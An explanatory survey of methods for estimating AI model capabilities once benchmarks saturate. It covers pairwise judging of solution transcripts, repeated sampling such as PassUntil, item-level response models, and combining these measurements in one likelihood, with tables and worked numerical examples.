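A *transcript* is the record of a model's work on a task, including its reasoning, messages and use of tools. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts of correct solutions can predict how well models do on harder tasks.

The researchers simulated saturation with past model releases so they could check the predictions. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as reference models for predicting the capabilities of the next group. A question counted as saturated if the three most capable reference models all answered it correctly. The researchers measured true capability by applying an item response model to the remaining, harder questions. The prediction methods received only correct transcripts from up to 100 saturated questions, so they couldn't use the number of right answers.

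The main test had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. All were open-weight, because closed developers often hide their models' reasoning. The table gives the mean squared error of five protocols in four domains.

| Protocol | Basis of the prediction | All | Science | Maths | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Average capability of the reference models | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
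| Text features | Length, hedging words, number of tool calls and so on | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Embeddings | A numerical summary of each transcript's text | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
| Absolute scoring | A language model's rating of each transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Pairwise judging | A language model's choice between two transcripts | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

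In pairwise judging, one of the strongest reference models compares two correct solutions to the same question and picks the one it rates as coming from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders. The protocol uses comparisons between reference models, whose capabilities are known, to work out how to convert the judge's choices into capability. Suppose the judge picks a target over a certain reference in 15 of 20 comparisons. The protocol adds 1 to each count to keep the log-odds finite, which gives ln(16/6), or 0.98. If one unit of capability normally shifts the judge's log-odds by 0.7, the target is 1.4 units above that reference. The protocol then averages such estimates, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge is more reliable.

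Pairwise judging reduced the squared error 5.3-fold compared with the baseline, so the typical error fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5. But the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than those of the previous half-year. The appendix lists every model's estimated capability, which allows a comparison with a stronger forecast. Average coding capability rose from −0.91 in early 2025 to 0.31 in late 2025. Assuming the same gain again gives a prediction of 1.52 for every model of early 2026, with a mean squared error of about 0.14, compared with 1.64 for the baseline and 0.11 for pairwise judging. In cybersecurity, the same simple forecast has an error of 0.13, compared with 1.70 for the baseline and 0.20 for pairwise judging. The comparison is rough because the listed capabilities are based on all the questions, not just the unsaturated ones, but it suggests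 that much of the 5.3-fold improvement came from recognising that newer models are better.

Extrapolating a trend can't reveal a change of pace, so transcripts would be most useful when progress departs from the trend. That happened in early 2025, when the first reasoning models arrived, but pairwise judging missed the change and predicted the five reasoning models' maths capabilities 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for the three other targets. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error for the reasoning models only to 3.37.

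The method was also unreliable in other periods. The researchers tested it on science and maths in each of five half-years, from early 2024 to early 2026. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten tests: maths in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026, and science in late 2024.

Pairwise judging's advantage also shrinks when saturation is more complete. Under the three-model rule, weaker models can still fail some of the questions counted as saturated. When the researchers kept only questions that every reference and target model solved, pairwise judging's error rose from 0.07 to 0.19 times the baseline's in coding and from 0.19 to 0.40 times in cybersecurity. It reached 0.81 times the baseline's error in maths and 1.18 times in science. Correct solutions to long tasks with tools probably differ more visibly than correct answers to short questions.

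In an example in the appendix, two models correctly answered a question about the energy levels of a quantum system. The judge preferred the answer that included a derivation and missed a mistake in it. A judge may therefore favor answers that show more working, and a model trained to show more might seem more capable than it is.

Closed models are harder to assess because their reasoning is hidden. Removing the reasoning from transcripts raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. In a separate coding test, pairwise judging without the reasoning still beat the baseline for all six closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

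### Many attempts at the same task

When a model scores zero, there are no correct solutions to compare, but more attempts at each task may produce some. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and on each attempt model A has a 0.02% chance of solving a task and model B has a 0.2% chance. With one attempt per task, A scores zero 99% of the time and B 90% of the time, so their scores will usually be identical. With 1,000 attempts per task, we would expect about 10 successes from A and 100 from B. From those counts, we would estimate B's success rate at ten times A's, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 19 times.

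*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method called PassUntil. The evaluator samples answers to a task until r are correct (r is usually 1 or 2) and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. Easy tasks need few attempts, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones.

The maximum-likelihood estimate r/K is too high on average. With r = 1, it averages 0.69% when the true rate is 0.1% and 26% when the true rate is 10%, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. If an analyst averaged such estimates over many tasks, a hundredfold improvement would therefore look like a 37-fold one. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) with r of at least 2 removes this bias, and so does fitting a trend directly to the numbers of attempts.

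PassUntil lowers the floor a long way but doesn't remove it, because Hu and colleagues stopped after about 100,000 attempts. A task with no success by then is a censored observation. We know only that the first success would take more attempts than that, which puts the success rate below about 0.003% with 95% confidence.

To test the method, Hu and colleagues trained two series of small language models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They detected success rates of around 1 in 100,000 where ordinary tests would have shown only zeros. The rates mostly followed

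p = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. They fitted this curve to the smaller models, task by task, and predicted the largest model's results. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% for the first series, and the true rate was 5.990%. The other three predictions missed by 2%, 3% and 19%, so the first was partly lucky.

On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns, success rose faster than the curve's formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models still had no successes at the cap. Measuring below the floor therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast of performance above it.

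Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a beta-binomial model to the numbers of successes and attempts on each task. The model can use tasks with no successes, and the number of attempts can vary between tasks, so they direct more attempts to the hardest ones. They tested its forecasts against 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The model assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and equally likely to succeed, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from their failures.

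A model that scores zero often has some ability. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), researchers selected problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. With another 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved about 19% of them.

On harder problems, extra attempts may reveal less. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the benchmark's problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, with smaller gains each time the number of runs doubled. Ten of the unsolved problems remained unsolved after 100 further attempts each. For each problem, 132 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.2%. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,000 attempts, so there would be an 88% chance that all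 132 attempts fail.

Repeated attempts can't reveal ability when a model can guess the answer. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Repeated attempts can also be too expensive. At $50 per attempt, 1,000 attempts at each of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects could cost $12 million, not including the cost of judging the results.

A signal that takes less computation to measure is the probability that a model assigns to a known correct solution, even if the model never produces that solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used this probability to predict success rates on maths problems. The fitted relationship was stable even when they used only models trained with about 100,000 times less computation than the target model. Relationships based on training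 computation alone became stable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's computation, but their predictions were about equally accurate. Using solution probabilities requires access to them, and a model may be able to produce a correct solution that differs from the reference.

### What individual questions add

An average score also doesn't show which questions a model got right. Suppose a 100-question benchmark has 90 routine questions and 10 hard ones, and two models both score 94%. Model A answers 88 routine questions and 6 hard ones correctly, while model B answers 84 routine questions and all 10 hard ones. Model B may be more capable than model A but make more careless mistakes.

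A Rasch model can't represent this, because it estimates capability from only the total number of right answers, so both models get the same estimate. If the hard questions are 4 log-odds more difficult than the routine ones, that estimate is 4.2 on a scale where the routine questions have difficulty 0.

Suppose that even a perfect model makes a careless slip on 4% of questions. The success probability becomes 0.96 × G(C − D), where G is the logistic curve, C is capability and D is difficulty. Model A's estimated capability is then 4.7. Model B's likelihood keeps rising with capability, so its answers give only a lower bound on its capability, much as a ceiling score does. At a capability of 4.7, Model B's likelihood is less than 3% of the value it approaches at very high capabilities. Allowing for slips therefore puts the models well apart, although the same answers put them level under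 the earlier assumption.

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that estimates of capability depend on a theory of how capability produces answers. Models with equal accuracy can get different estimates if questions have different slopes, because a right answer counts for more on a question with a steeper slope. Question-level data let analysts compare such theories. For example, if model B retook the test and missed different routine questions, that would support the idea of random slips.

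Small differences on hard questions can also be due to chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark's 48 hardest problems. Each run solved six, but together they solved eight, so each solved two that the other missed. If the runs had come from two different models, an analyst might have mistaken this chance variation for different strengths.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that evaluators generate question-level results whenever they run a benchmark, but usually discard them after calculating the average. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Each data set covers between 11 and 252 models, so some questions have too few results to estimate their difficulty reliably. Ho and colleagues, who had to work with average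 scores, see a question-level version of their method as a promising next step.

Question-level data can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen on the basis of earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score, which reduced testing by 97% to 99%. Evaluators could use the time saved to run harder questions or repeated attempts. But choosing questions this way can't measure ability beyond a benchmark's hardest question. If every model answers every question correctly, question-level data add no information to the average score.

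### What each source costs and assumes

| Data | Extra cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Limit scores with Tobit | None | The trend and the bell curve continue unchanged beyond the limit |
| Repeated attempts | Up to thousands of runs per task | Attempts are independent, and guessing doesn't work |
| Question-level results | Little, if the evaluator kept them | Each question has the same difficulty and slope for every model |
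| Pairwise transcript judging | About $55 to $105 for each half-year's models | Transcripts reflect capability in new models as they did in older ones |

Repeated attempts come closest to measuring the missing quantity directly. They also make it possible to count rare failures at the ceiling, although faulty questions may cause many of those failures. Judging transcripts takes fewer resources, but its main assumption has already failed once, with the first reasoning models. The assumption behind question-level models is easier to check while a benchmark still produces both right and wrong answers.

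### Putting the measurements into one likelihood

An analyst doesn't have to choose between Tobit and the new data. The likelihood for many benchmarks already averages over each AI model's possible capabilities C, and new measurements enter as extra factors inside that average:

∫ (score factors at C) × (1/v) φ((q − C)/v) × (1/w) φ((C − a − bt)/w) dC

Here q is the capability estimated from transcripts, v is the standard deviation of its error, and w is the standard deviation of capabilities around the trend. The score factors can be Tobit factors if only overall scores are available. If question-level results exist, they become a product over questions of

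p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where p = G(α(C − D))

for k successes in n attempts. The same factor works for PassUntil, because the rule for when to stop doesn't depend on the unknown capability except through the results already observed. A task with no successes in 100,000 attempts contributes (1 − p)^100,000.

Even a rough capability estimate from transcripts can reverse which trend line the data favour. For example, a model scores at a ceiling of 1, and two trend lines predict latent capabilities of 1.1 and 1.5 for it, both with errors of standard deviation 0.10. The ceiling score alone favours the higher line by a factor of 1.2. If transcripts give an estimate of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the combined data favour the lower line by a factor of 3.2.

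Some papers already mix types of data in this way. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines right and wrong answers with the probabilities that some models reveal for the correct option, which puts these models on the same scale as those that don't reveal them. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) adds the length of a model's written reasoning, on the grounds that longer reasoning tends to accompany stronger ability. Jo and Wilson warn that the amount of computation also reflects prompts, budgets and design choices. A developer who reduces the computation used for reasoning could therefore seem to have released a weaker model.

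Averaging over models does not remove errors they share. Suppose each transcript estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 that is the same for all models from one half-year because their style biases the judge's scores. The average of eight models then has a standard error of 0.51. An analyst who treated all the errors as independent would report 0.21, and the likelihood would give the transcripts far too much weight. The analyst can correct this by adding a common error term for each combination of judge and half-year, with a spread estimated from past periods that include early 2025.
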